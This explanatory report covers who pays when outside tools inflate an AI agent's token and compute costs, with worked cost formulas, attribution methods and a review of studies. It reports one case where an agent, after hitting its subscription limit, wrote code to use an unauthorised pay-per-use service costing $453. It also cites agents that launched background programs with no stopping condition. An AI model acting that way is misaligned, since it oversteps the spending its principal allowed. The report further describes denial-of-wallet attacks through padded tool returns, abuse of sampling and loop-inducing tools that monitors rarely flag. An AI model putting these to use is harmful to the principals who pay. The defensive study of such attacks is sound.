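# Who pays when third-party tools steer an AI agent's spending

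## How can an outside tool change what an AI agent spends?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as searching the web, running programs or placing orders. For many of these actions, the agent calls a tool, a service that often belongs to another company. The model takes the tool's response into account when choosing its next step, so a tool can change how long the agent works, how much text it reads and what it buys. The principal, the person or firm the agent acts for, pays for all of it.

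A tool steers an agent when its description, or the content it returns, influences in any way what the agent does next. Most steering is harmless, and a tool that did none would be useless, because an agent that ignores search results gains nothing from searching. Disputes are about the induced cost, the part of a bill that would not exist if the tool had behaved as the principal could reasonably expect.

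### One task, from instruction to bill

An agent runs inside a host, a program that assembles each input for the model, calls the tools and decides what earlier material to keep. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding programs, are hosts. A model provider runs the model and charges for its use. Some customers reach the provider through a broker, which routes model calls to providers and bills for them. Each outside tool has a tool operator, and many principals find their tools in a marketplace, a service that lists tools or agents and may also handle payments. One company can hold several of these roles. Anthropic sells model use, makes hosts, lists other people's tools in a directory and runs its own web search tool.

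Hosts and tools commonly exchange calls and returns through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic presented in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* as a replacement for separate connectors to each data source. The MCP project compares the standard to a USB-C port.

A hypothetical firm has a research agent that makes 20 model calls per task and starts from a prompt of 2,000 tokens. Providers measure and charge for text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the firm pays $3 per million input tokens. An update to the outside search tool the agent uses increases the length of each tool response from 800 tokens to 4,000.

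When an employee starts a task by typing a question, the host builds the first model input from its standing instructions, the question and a description of every available tool. Those descriptions cost money from the start. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on coding agents, points out that they take up space in the prompt on every call and use tokens even if the agent never uses the tool. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) counted about 8,700 tokens of tool descriptions in an unmodified copy of Claude Code.

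The model then requests a call to the search tool with certain words. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers such calls, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without waiting for a person. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but it does not require any particular way of asking. The host passes the request to the operator's server and receives the tool return. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation history stays with the host, so the operator cannot see how many later model calls will include its results or what those calls cost.

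A tool's returns become expensive at the next model call, because a language model keeps no memory between calls and the host has to resend the prompt, the question, the first request and the first return. Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, calls this a "context snowball". If the invented firm's host keeps everything, the model reads the first search result up to 19 times before the task ends, and the provider counts it each time.

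In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for tool output that carries over into the model's later inputs. They argue that the decisive choice belongs to the host, which determines whether and in what form the output enters the next input. A tool can also raise the token bill by prompting the model to write longer answers or make more calls.

A host could delete old tool returns, but that is risky. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) deleted single early observations from synthetic agent transcripts, and the success rate fell from 100 percent to 1 percent or less. In a separate test, they compressed irrelevant material but kept the passage that held the answer, and quality barely changed. In real use, though, that passage is not identified in advance. Hosts can also cap the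 length of a return. Anthropic's *What is MCP?* gives a maximum of 25,000 tokens for a tool result, and the invented search tool's results would be well under that limit both before and after its update.

### Three kinds of spending

The agent's spending falls into three kinds, with different payees.

| Kind of spending | Who sends the invoice | Who gains from a larger one |
|---|---|---|
| Model tokens | The model provider, or a broker or cloud company that resells access | The model provider, and any reseller whose fees grow with use |
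| Computing the agent rents | The cloud company or model provider that rents it out | The same company |
| Purchases and paid tool calls | The seller or the tool operator | The seller or the tool operator, and any marketplace that takes a commission |

According to Anthropic's *Pricing* page, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Many models work through a problem before they answer, which can produce output that the customer never sees. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these hidden reasoning tokens, and OpenAI charges for them as output. If a response hits its token limit during this stage, the customer can pay for it without getting a visible answer.

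Input costs less when it is cached, meaning that the host resends text the provider has recently processed and stored. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text on most of its models and a twentieth on Opus 5.5. Even so, re-reading accounts for most of the cost of long sessions. Park and colleagues found that it made up as much as 73 percent of total cost in real-world use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a study of coding agents, also found that input accounts for more of the bill than output, even with caching. The price does not depend on whether the text helped, and Lu and colleagues describe the charge for old context as "only weakly connected" to its contribution to the answer.

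Resellers differ in what they earn from a bigger token bill. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the broker OpenRouter calculates the cost from the provider's token count and deducts it from the customer's prepaid credits. It adds no markup to the provider's price but charges a fee on credit purchases, so it earns more when customers use credits faster. For customers who use their own provider accounts, it charges 5 percent on usage above a monthly allowance. Hugging Face passes on provider prices with no added fee, according to its *Inference Providers documentation*.

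Providers often charge for rented computing by time. Anthropic charges $0.05 an hour for each container in which an agent executes code, after a free monthly allowance, and $0.08 an hour while a session of its managed agent service is running. At those rates, a tool would have to trigger a great many sessions to run up a large bill. An agent with access to a company's cloud account can rent much larger machines, so a recommendation in a tool's output to run a bigger job, or to run the same job again, can add more to the bill.

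Purchases and paid tool calls are the only kind of spending in which the tool operator may be the payee. A single call can produce two charges, as when a tool pays an invoice and its operator also charges a fee for the call (Canton 2026, *Who told the agent it could spend?*). The big marketplaces currently restrict this category. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* permit sales of physical goods only, and Anthropic's Software Directory Policy excludes tools that move money for users unless Anthropic agrees in writing.

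The company that operates a tool is usually not the one paid for the model tokens the tool adds. When the invented firm's search tool starts to return 4,000 tokens, the model provider collects the extra money. The tool operator neither receives nor pays any of it, so it has no financial reason to notice. Sometimes the model provider also operates the tool. Anthropic, for example, charges $10 per 1,000 searches for its web search tool and also bills the results as input tokens, in the turn that fetched them and in later turns.

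The contracts follow the same split. The principal agrees to pay the provider or broker for tokens processed, whatever caused them. The principal may have no agreement with the tool operator beyond terms of use. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) observes that users typically accept such terms once, with little thought, and adopt the tool at their own risk. Burgess argues from a theory of cooperation between independent parties, so this is an account of how responsibility ought to follow control, not of how a court would rule.

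A third contract binds the operator to the marketplace. Anthropic's Software Directory Terms require the operator to warrant that its software complies with the directory policy and to indemnify Anthropic against claims that arise from it. They also state that a listing creates no partnership or agency between the two. Under the policy, MCP servers "must be frugal with their use of tokens", and the tokens a call uses should roughly match the complexity or impact of the task. But the operator gives its warranty to Anthropic, and the terms contain no matching promise to the user whose bill went up.

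### Four explanations for a longer return

A search tool's returns could grow from 800 to 4,000 tokens for different reasons, depending on what the operator knew or intended. That difference is likely to matter to anyone deciding who should pay.

The operator may honestly believe that fuller results are better. Long output is normal. Anthropic estimates that an average web page comes to about 2,500 tokens and a research paper to about 125,000. But when Park and colleagues traced tool output through benchmark runs, they found that agents later used 27 percent of its tokens and that 36 percent of outputs went entirely unused. Their measure probably undercounts useful output, since it counts a line as used only if the agent later refers to a value in it. A line that rules out a wrong file can be useful even if the agent never mentions it. Their tests were also mostly coding work, with file reads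 the biggest source of output, so the share could be quite different for an outside search tool.

Careless design is different because the operator could have avoided the added cost with ordinary attention. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), found that they often misstate or omit key facts, which leads to trial and error. Every failed attempt requires another model call. MCP encourages hosts to show a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. This works well if the message explains the problem, such as that a departure date must be in the future, but a bare "error" leaves the model to guess. The order of a tool list can also affect spending. The MCP specification recommends a fixed order, partly because a stable prompt is easier to cache, so an operator whose server shuffles the list can cost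 principals their cache discount even if the server returns no extra text.

A tool's operator does not profit merely because an agent uses more tokens. It profits if it charges per call and its responses prompt more calls, or if it sells goods, or takes money from those who do, and the agent buys. Marketplace rules address this kind of steering. OpenAI bars advertising and descriptions that push the model to prefer one plugin over others, and Anthropic rejects descriptions that promote products or tell Claude to call tools the user did not request. These rules are evidence that the marketplaces expect such conduct, but they do not show how common it is.

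A tool's operator can also profit from users' tokens without receiving any money. MCP's sampling feature lets a tool's server request text from the host's model. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes how an operator could use this to run its own work on users' models at the users' expense. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, lists sampling as proposed for deprecation and advises operators to call model providers directly, but the feature remains in the July 2026 specification.

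Denial of wallet is an attack that makes a victim pay for resources it did not need, and the attacker may want nothing more than that loss. In the version that Zhang and colleagues study, a tool returns a plausible answer padded with useless text and suggests a further check. The host keeps the answer, and the provider bills for it again on each later call. The attacker needs only to control what an already approved tool returns, without a password or access to the victim's machines. The padded answer can match the tool's declared format and suit the task, so it is hard to distinguish from the work of an honest but long-winded operator. The operator may in fact be honest, because an intruder who has taken over its server can send the same padding in its name.

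## How large can the extra cost be?

A padded tool return costs the principal the same whether the tool's operator is honest or hostile. The cost depends on the return's length and, even more, on how many model calls follow it, because the host resends whatever it keeps of the return with each call.

### The arithmetic of kept returns

Suppose an agent makes N model calls and starts from a prompt of P tokens. Every call except the last leads to a tool return of T tokens, and the host keeps all of them in full. The model reads P tokens on the first call, P + T on the second, P + 2T on the third and P + (N − 1)T on the last. Over the whole task it reads the prompt N times. It reads the first return N − 1 times, the second N − 2 times and the final one once, which makes N(N − 1)/2 readings in all. The total input is therefore:

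N·P + T·N(N − 1)/2

For the invented firm's research agent, N is 20 and P is 2,000, so the model reads a search result 190 times during one task.

| | 800-token returns | 4,000-token returns |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, read 20 times | 40,000 tokens | 40,000 tokens |
| Returns, 190 readings | 152,000 tokens | 760,000 tokens |
| Total input | 192,000 tokens | 800,000 tokens |
| Cost at $3 per million | $0.58 | $2.40 |

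The update to the search tool adds $1.82 to each task, or about $18,240 over 10,000 tasks. Yet each search result grew by only 3,200 tokens, which cost about one cent to read once.

The number of calls matters more than the length of the returns because the formula squares the number of calls. If the firm's tasks took 40 calls instead of 20, the long returns would bring the bill to $9.60 per task, four times as much. A tool that prompts an agent to make extra calls can therefore cost more than one that only sends too much text. A return also adds more to the bill the earlier it arrives. A single 4,000-token return adds 23 cents if it arrives after the first of 20 calls, but only about one cent just before the last.

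These figures leave out output tokens, which would raise the bill, and cache discounts, which would lower it. If the provider charged full price for the first reading of each return and a tenth of that for every later one, the update would add about $0.35 per task instead of $1.82, before any fee for storing text in the cache. But a firm can't count on that discount. In one set of tests by Zhang and colleagues, caching cut the bill by half at one provider, Mistral, and by less than 1 percent at another, Groq.

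The formula gives a total for the whole task but doesn't determine how much of it to attribute to the tool and how much to the host that kept everything.

### What a hostile tool added in tests

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported on 243 runs of an agent, with models from six families, that tested how much a hostile tool could raise these costs. Each session began with a very short instruction. In the attack runs, the agent called a tool that gave plausible but costly answers. Using the provider's token counts, the researchers divided the total input in a session by the input of its first call. The highest ratio was 14,293.

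The most expensive attack session cost $3.40 at list prices, against $0.025 for the most expensive harmless one. The ratio of a session's total tokens to its first call's tokens can be huge even when the bill is small, if the first call is tiny. Suppose the first call contains 100 tokens and the whole session contains 1,429,300. The ratio is 14,293, but at $3 per million tokens the session costs $4.29. If the first call had contained 2,000 tokens and the total had been the same, the ratio would be about 715 and the session would still cost $4.29.

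The ratio is also high when nothing is wrong. The invented firm's agent reads 96 times as much input in total as its first input with the short search results and 400 times as much with the long ones, although the update only made the bill about four times as large. One harmless run in the tests had a ratio of 208.7.

The dollar figures are a better guide to the loss. The median attack session cost about $0.72, roughly 50 times the $0.014 for the median harmless one. This comparison is rough because only 78 sessions had a list price, and only nine of those were harmless. Losses could also exceed $3.40, because the researchers capped the number of turns and the budget in their live experiments. Still, the average attack session cost $0.82 in total, less than the $1.82 that the invented firm's non-malicious search tool adds to every task. The prices and the number of calls differ, but an ordinary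 tool with verbose output can cost as much as an attack when it is used heavily.

Results varied greatly by model. Under the simplest attack, the total input in the median GPT-4o session was 5,778 times the first input, compared with 36 times in a harmless session. With Llama 3.3 70B, the ratio was about 40 under attack and 42 in a harmless session, because the attacked agent always stopped within two turns. Across models and attack types, the ratio tended to rise with the number of turns (correlation 0.79).

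In another of the study's tests, the attack and harmless sessions all took four turns and four tool calls. The attack sessions cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as the harmless ones. There were only five sessions in each condition, but the result fits the formula, in which padding adds a limited amount to the cost over a few calls and the large multiples come from keeping the agent running for more calls.

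GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and none of the six families tested is among the strongest at the end of 2026. A newer model might detect a pointless request sooner, but it might also continue for many more calls, which would make a successful attack more expensive. The tests can't show which effect is larger.

### Why other experiments report smaller multiples

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, measured output instead of input. They altered tools so that agents made more calls, and wrote more text in each call, before receiving the correct result. With Mistral Large on one set of test questions, average output rose 658-fold, from 87 tokens per question to 57,255. The smallest increase among the six models was about 66-fold.

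This multiple compares the altered tool with the original on the same questions, so it comes closer to measuring the induced cost than a comparison with a session's own first call does. But the baseline is again very small. At $20 per million output tokens, 57,255 tokens cost about $1.15.

The principal may have no reason to suspect anything, because the answers are usually still correct. In the run with the 658-fold increase, the agent completed 78 percent of the questions, compared with 84 percent with the original tool. Safety models that reviewed the full record of each session flagged fewer than 3 percent of the attacks. Zhou and colleagues also tried limits on tokens and tool calls, which reduced the worst-case cost. But the attack tended to use up whatever the limit allowed, so a principal with a generous limit should expect to lose most of it.

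When the same attack hits a firm that runs its own model, the firm pays for the extra electricity and loses computing capacity. Energy use in these tests rose by roughly 100 to 560 times, and other work on the same machines ran at about half its normal speed. The tests ran in a simulator, with prepared tool responses and questions that needed only one tool. Longer tasks with several tools could give quite different results.

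Two further studies reported smaller increases. *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent used up to 142 times as many tokens when tools led it in a loop, according to Zhang and colleagues. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Feng and Wang, 2026) studied OpenClaw, a program for running agents. The extra cost came from a skill, a package of instructions that a user adds to an agent, rather than from the output of a remote tool. Zhang and colleagues put the increase at six to seven times in a realistic setup with a commercial model service, and about nine times in a configuration where the attack failed but was still expensive.

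A harmful skill and a harmful return reach the agent by different routes, so the lower figure does not prove that real agents are nearly safe. But *Clawdrain* raises a fair objection to simulator results. Its agents had general-purpose tools, such as a command line, and could combine them as they worked, which changes how a draining attack unfolds. The paper also distinguishes interfaces by how much the user can see. A chat window may show every tool call, while a scheduled agent can run with no visible output, so the same waste could continue for much longer.

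The choice of measure alone can produce most of these differences. For the invented firm, the search tool's update is a 400-fold increase if one compares all input with the first call, about a fourfold increase if one compares it with the same task before the update, and no increase if one counts only output and the agent writes no more than before. Only the second comparison measures how much extra the firm paid.

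### Keeping, dropping or compressing old returns

Zhang and colleagues ran 12 tasks under three policies at two providers to find out how much of the cost comes from keeping old returns. The first policy kept every return in full. The second kept only the newest and replaced each older one with a short marker of its source. The third replaced older returns with brief summaries of their facts, which the host produced by fixed rules without another model call. The agent started afresh under each policy, so the comparison includes any change in its behaviour.

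At Mistral, on tasks where later returns repeated the useful facts, keeping every return cost 35.9 percent more than dropping old ones and 30.0 percent more than compressing them. At Groq, the differences were 22.3 and 21.2 percent. These differences are far smaller than the multiples from the attack runs, and amounted to about a hundredth of a cent per session. But they are more useful to a firm that wants to reduce its ordinary bill, because they come from running the same tasks under different rules.

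Dropping old returns saved money but caused some tasks to fail. On tasks where each step supplied a record that the agent needed later, dropping gave 2 successes out of 12 at each provider, while compression gave 10 at one and 11 at the other. Lu and colleagues' deletion tests also showed this danger. Compression did well here partly because the tasks had clear facts for fixed rules to extract. An open-ended research task would be a harder test, because nobody knows in advance which passage will matter.

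### Four limits on the host's side

Compression makes each call cheaper but doesn't stop a tool from prompting more calls. Zhang and colleagues therefore added four limits that the host checks before it sends the next call. They tested strict, middle and relaxed settings for these limits.

| Limit | Middle setting |
|---|---|
| Amount of input | 20,000 tokens per turn and 50,000 per session |
| Sudden growth | Input grows by more than 10,000 tokens in one step, or by more than 2,000 tokens and three times the size of the first call |
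| Tool calls | 5 turns in a row with tool calls, 3 calls in one turn and 15 in total |
| Cost | $0.10 per session |

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks under all three settings, and the limits stopped every one. The growth alarm usually went off first, and at the middle setting it also went off in 2 of 1,050 harmless runs. In live tests, the limits stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions before the next model call. A provider's own cap on message size stopped the other two.

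The middle limit on tool calls interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks, which had 8 to 12 steps each. A revised rule applied the limit on consecutive calls only when the kept text was growing. This rule interrupted none of the tasks, but the cost limit still ended seven early.

The next version raised the budget from $0.10 to $0.13 and then $0.16 as the agent reached set milestones, which the host had to confirm. With this rule, 22 of 24 tasks succeeded, compared with 13 of 24 under the fixed limit, and the average cost rose from $0.099 to $0.113. Some of that advantage may come from the order of the runs. Under the fixed limit, 4 of 12 tasks succeeded when they ran first, with nothing in the cache, and 9 of 12 when they ran second.

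The invented firm could not use these numbers unchanged. Even with the short search results, its agent would pass $0.10 on the eighth of its 20 calls. The update would not trigger the middle growth alarm, since 4,000 extra tokens per call is only twice the size of the first input. Growth alarms suit sudden attacks, but to detect a steady increase across thousands of tasks, the firm would have to compare the cost of a typical task before and after the tool changed. Zhang and colleagues likewise advise each firm to set limits based on its own budgets and tasks.

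Their scan of 3,830 public code repositories for MCP servers and connection software found code resembling at least one of the four limits in 71 of them, or 1.9 percent. None had all four. Manual checks of a sample supported the classification. However, they argue that these limits belong in the host, and the scan mostly covered the tool's side of the connection. It shows that people who install a tool can rarely rely on the tool's code to contain spending, but it doesn't show what protection Claude Code, Codex or another host provides.

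### Overruns without an attacker

Some of the largest losses on record involve no attack. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents that ran over budget between 2023 and 2026, taken from public problem reports for 21 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150. Another spent $235 in four days on Claude Code because of a loop in compaction, the step that shortens a long conversation to save tokens.

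Khan sorted a wider set of 110 entries into eight types of failure. This set adds requests for budget controls and developers' admissions that such controls were missing. The most common type, with 27 entries, was an agent that kept retrying a step. Another 22 entries involved problems with how the software reported or tracked costs. Thirteen involved context that kept growing, which is also what makes retained tool returns expensive, and 13 involved storage. In 12 entries the software had no working budget control, and in 11 several agents working in parallel overspent. The last two types, with six entries each, were settings that never reached the provider and images or other media that inflated the input. One image produced an input of 254,201 tokens.

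One incident can fit several of these types. A retry loop, for instance, also makes the context grow. This is partly why a second person who sorted the entries independently agreed only moderately with the first.

A budget setting may not prevent such losses. Khan tested five existing ways to limit an agent, and all of them let it exceed a two-cent cap in each of 30 nearly identical runs. Some limited the number of steps, but one step can cost far more than another. Others tracked the cost but checked it only after each call, when the money was already spent. Three agents running in parallel can also each find that enough money remains, start work at the same moment and together exceed the budget. Reserving the maximum cost before each call prevented these overruns in the tests, but it sometimes meant refusing a call that would have fitted the budget.

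The problem persists with newer models. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user describes asking ten Codex sessions in July 2026 to analyse a large batch of images and videos and to keep working until they had finished. The sessions ran GPT-5.6 Sol on a subscription plan. The user had prohibited several things but had not thought to forbid OpenAI's pay-per-use service. When one session reached its subscription limit, it wrote a program that used that service, and the bill came to $453 in one day. This is one person's account, but the bill is more than 100 times the cost of the most expensive attack session in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

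Computing costs can build up in a similar way. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system, found that the agents got into circular conversations that used up resources. They also started background programs with no stopping condition in response to harmless requests. On a rented machine, such a program can keep adding to the bill after the agent has finished its task, and the token formula doesn't cover this cost.

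Khan's catalogue can't show how common overruns are. Khan chose projects that either offered a budget setting or already had a report of excessive spending, then searched them for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". This is a good way to find failures, but estimating their frequency would also require knowing how many agents ran without trouble. The search covered only English-language projects with at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and left out closed products and losses not reported publicly. In a separate check of 20 popular projects chosen without the spending-related search, 12 had at least one report of a possible overrun, but this doesn't show what share of agents overspend.

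The catalogue also doesn't count the overruns caused by third-party tools. None of its eight types is defined by who operated the tool, and Khan treats deliberate attacks through a compromised tool as a separate threat from the "benign" overruns in the collection. Some of the retry loops may well have begun when an outside tool returned a useless error message. To count these cases, someone would have to go back to the original reports and establish which tool the agent called, who ran it and what it returned.

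## Can the extra cost be traced to one tool?

Even when the records of an overrun show which tool the agent called and what the tool returned, someone has to decide how much of the bill to attribute to that tool. One way is to count only the tool's own fee. Another is to count every token the tool returned, each time the provider billed for it. A third is to compare the actual run with one in which the tool behaved normally.

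These methods give very different amounts for the invented firm's research task. The table assumes that the host keeps every return in full, that short returns are normal, and that the tool charges one cent per search, as Anthropic does for its own search tool.

| Method | 800-token returns | 4,000-token returns |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's own fee, for 19 searches | $0.19 | $0.19 |
| Every returned token, each time it is billed | $0.46 | $2.28 |
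| Difference from a normal run | $0 | $1.82 |

The fee is the easiest amount to establish because it appears on the operator's invoice. But it doesn't include model tokens, so it stayed at $0.19 when the update quadrupled the token bill.

### Counting every token the tool returned

A full count requires the length of each return, a list of the model inputs that included it, and the price the provider applied each time. *Total Cost of Agency* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) describes an exact way to measure the length. The host assembles the model's input with and without the added text, counts the tokens in each version with the provider's tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), and takes the difference. The count is free and takes about ten milliseconds.

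Singh and colleagues built this method for earlier results that agents pass along a chain, but a host could also use it for tool returns. In their 200-task benchmark, these results made up about 12 percent of the bill. That share rose from 8.4 percent in chains two steps deep to 27.6 percent in chains six steps deep.

Caching complicates the price because storing text in the cache for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, at the rates Singh and colleagues cite. At $3 per million tokens, a 4,000-token return costs 1.5 cents on the call that stores it and about a tenth of a cent on each later call that reads it from the cache. If the host changes something near the start of the prompt, the provider may have to process the same return at full price again, even though the tool returned nothing new.

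The share of tokens that something uses can be a poor guide to its share of the cost. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran a coding agent 2,700 times, and 96.3 percent of its input came from the cache. Output made up 2.7 percent of the tokens but 51.1 percent of the cost.

Even an exact count of the tool's cost includes useful text. For the invented firm, that count was $0.46 per task before the update, when nothing was wrong. The count also includes the cost of the host's decision to keep old returns. It misses costs the tool causes elsewhere. For example, if a search result prompts the agent to open ten web pages with a different tool, the text of those pages is counted against that other tool.

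Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their count "says nothing counterfactual", meaning it can't show what would have happened without the text. In one test, for example, they reduced the number of earlier results an agent could draw on from 32 to 2. The removed tokens accounted for a saving of 4.1 percent, but the bill fell by 6.7 percent. Shorter answers may explain the rest, but the researchers didn't measure this, and they ran each setting with only one random seed.

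### Comparing the run with a normal one

The closest we can come to measuring the cost a tool induces is to compare the agent's spending with its spending when the tool behaves normally, using an example such as the tool's previous version. The task, model and host settings have to be the same, and the comparison needs many runs because an agent can spend quite different amounts on the same task.

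In Smékal's tests, the cost of identical runs typically varied by a factor of 1.34. If the invented firm's tasks vary as much, a task that typically costs $2.40 would cost between $1.79 and $3.22 (the typical cost divided and multiplied by 1.34) in roughly two thirds of runs, with no change in the tool.

A fourfold increase would still show up in a handful of runs. A 10 percent increase would take about 150 runs with each version of the tool to give an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level. That estimate uses the standard formula for comparing two averages, applied to the logarithm of cost:

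2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ln 1.34)² / (ln 1.10)² ≈ 148

An agent's spending can vary widely between runs of the same task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* compared four runs of the same agent on each of 500 coding problems. On average, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and token use differed by up to a factor of 30. *TokenCast* (2026) also found a wide spread when GPT-5.4 repeated 48 tasks from four benchmarks. In the coding study, the expensive runs contained more repeated views and edits of the same files, so repeated calls alone aren't evidence of a faulty tool.

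More runs give a better average, but they can't show what caused a particular call. Suppose a search tool's output suggests a second search to confirm the result. If agents make that second search in six of ten runs without the suggestion and in all ten with it, the suggestion adds four searches per ten runs, but we can't tell which four. This hardly matters to a firm with a claim over 10,000 tasks, but a user who disputes a single run can offer only a probability that the suggestion caused the extra search.

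The $1.82 figure assumes that the agent makes 20 calls with either version of the search tool. If the normal version's short results often lacked the answer and the agent needed 30 calls, the normal task would cost $1.22, and the extra cost of the long results would fall to $1.18.

*Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence within a single run by working backwards from a passage in an agent's conversation to the earlier turns and tool results it drew on, then repeating the search from each of those. In its tests, this roughly doubled a standard accuracy score compared with methods that search only once. The result depends on the quality of the underlying scoring method, and the computation can grow exponentially with the number of steps traced. Such a trace could show that the agent took a web address from a search result, but not whether it would have found the same address another way.

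### When the tool and the host cause the cost together

The calculations so far take the host's behaviour as fixed. But the host could cut each search result to 200 tokens after the model has read it once. Over the whole task, the model would read 19 results at full length and then make 171 further readings of the shortened versions. With long returns, the total input would be:

40,000 + (19 × 4,000) + (171 × 200) = 150,200 tokens, or $0.451

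The same calculation for the other combinations gives four possible costs per task.

| | Host cuts returns after first use | Host keeps returns in full |
|---|---|---|
| 800-token returns | $0.268 | $0.576 |
| 4,000-token returns | $0.451 | $2.400 |

The firm pays $2.132 more in the most expensive case than in the cheapest. Longer returns add $0.182 on their own, and keeping returns in full adds $0.308 on its own. The remaining $1.642 arises only when both happen, because the model then reads 3,200 extra tokens another 171 times.

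The bill would have been $1.949 lower if the host had cut the tool's returns, and $1.824 lower if the returns had stayed short. The tool's operator and the host's developer can therefore each correctly point to a saving the other could have made. Charging each party the amount it could have prevented would bring in $3.773, more than the entire bill.

### Dividing the joint part

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is one way to divide a joint result. Lloyd Shapley's *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For a bill, the calculation starts from the normal case and adds each party's actual behaviour one at a time, measuring how much each adds to the cost. Each party's share is the average of its additions over every possible order.

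With a tool and a host, there are two orders:

| Order | Added by the tool | Added by the host |
|---|---|---|
| Tool first, then host | $0.182 | $1.949 |
| Host first, then tool | $1.824 | $0.308 |
| Average | $1.003 | $1.129 |

The tool's share is about $1.00 and the host's is about $1.13. With two parties, the method assigns each the amount it would have caused alone plus half of the $1.642 they caused jointly.

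*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which applies the method to groups of AI agents, lists four properties, and only the Shapley value has all four. The shares add up to the whole amount. Parties with the same effect get the same share, and a party with no effect gets nothing. Dividing two bills separately gives the same result as dividing their total.

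The calculation becomes impractical with many parties. Ten tools that could each behave normally or abnormally make 1,024 combinations, and each combination needs enough runs to average out random variation. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), a method for training groups of agents, avoids testing every combination by removing one agent at a time and measuring the change in the result. Dividing a bill this way can count the joint cost twice, as in the $3.773 total.

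Dividing the joint part equally is also a choice. *How to Share Joint Liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2024) studies damage that several wrongdoers cause together. It shows that a weighted Shapley value can account for degrees of misconduct, and that any division no group of wrongdoers could object to implies a set of weights. For example, if a court charged the search tool's operator $1.50, it would in effect assign the operator 80 percent of the joint part.

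An earlier article, *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016), compares the weighted version with the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. The Restatement proposes dividing a loss first by causation and then by responsibility. On this approach, measurement can supply the $0.182, $0.308 and $1.642, but someone still has to judge how to divide the last amount.

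### What counts as normal behaviour

The Shapley calculation starts from an assumption about how the tool and the host should have behaved. Changing that assumption changes both the calculated excess for the same $2.40 run and how that excess is attributed.

| Normal search result | Normal host practice | Excess cost | Tool's share | Host's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 tokens | Cut after first use | $2.132 | $1.003 | $1.129 |
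| 800 tokens | Keep in full | $1.824 | $1.824 | $0 |
| 4,000 tokens | Cut after first use | $1.949 | $0 | $1.949 |
| 4,000 tokens | Keep in full | $0 | $0 | $0 |

More precise measurement can't decide between these rows, but a contract could if the tool's provider promised in its listing to keep results to 800 tokens or fewer, or the host promised in its documentation to shorten old results. Without such a promise, the parties would have to argue from custom, such as the length of the tool's earlier results or the usual practice of similar hosts.

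The existing rules leave room for argument. The firm could cite Anthropic's rule that operators be frugal with tokens, but the operator could answer that 4,000 tokens is far below Anthropic's maximum for a tool result. The host's developer could argue for keeping old tool results because some tasks failed when Zhang and colleagues dropped them. The firm could answer that compression avoided most of those failures.

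### What tracing and billing standards record

All of these methods except the fee require records that connect a tool's result to the later model calls that included it. The most widely applicable format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. In the April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the record of a model call includes total input tokens and separate counts for tokens read from or written to the cache. The record of a tool call includes the tool's name and, if available, an identifier for the call. It includes the tool's result only if the firm chooses to store it.

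The tool call's identifier appears again in the records of later model calls only if the firm also logs the full messages. OpenTelemetry advises against capturing these by default because they are often large and sensitive. Its format has no field for the number of tokens in a single tool return, and Microsoft notes in a post about its own cost-control system that the format has no field for cost or budget either. The standard has become more detailed over time. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.39 introduced conventions for MCP and version 1.41 added reasoning tokens.

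A firm with full message logs could still trace the extra cost to a tool call by finding the call's identifier in each later model input, counting the tokens in the attached result and applying the provider's price. This is harder if the host has merged several results into one summary, because the original identifiers may be gone. OpenTelemetry also lets logging software shorten messages, which would make the token count too low.

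Billing standards work at a coarser level than the output of individual tools. The FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification (FOCUS) is a common format for bills from cloud and software companies. Version 1.3 added a way to split the cost of shared resources such as containers and databases, according to the FinOps Foundation's *Introducing FOCUS 1.3* (2025). A model input that contains output from several tools is also a shared resource, but splitting its cost would require a token count for each tool's output.

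FOCUS 1.4, ratified in June 2026, lets customers match usage records to lines on an invoice. *Introducing FOCUS 1.4* (Alpay and Cowsert, 2026) leaves the economics of tokens to version 1.5. Techstrong.it reports that version 1.5 will add list prices and token tracking.

Some cost tools already combine usage and prices. The software company Harness multiplies the token counts in OpenTelemetry records by the model's price and groups the results by customer or user. ClawTrace, according to the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), records the token costs of model, tool and sub-agent calls, along with which call started which. Those links can show that one agent launched another, but not that a later model call re-read an old search result.

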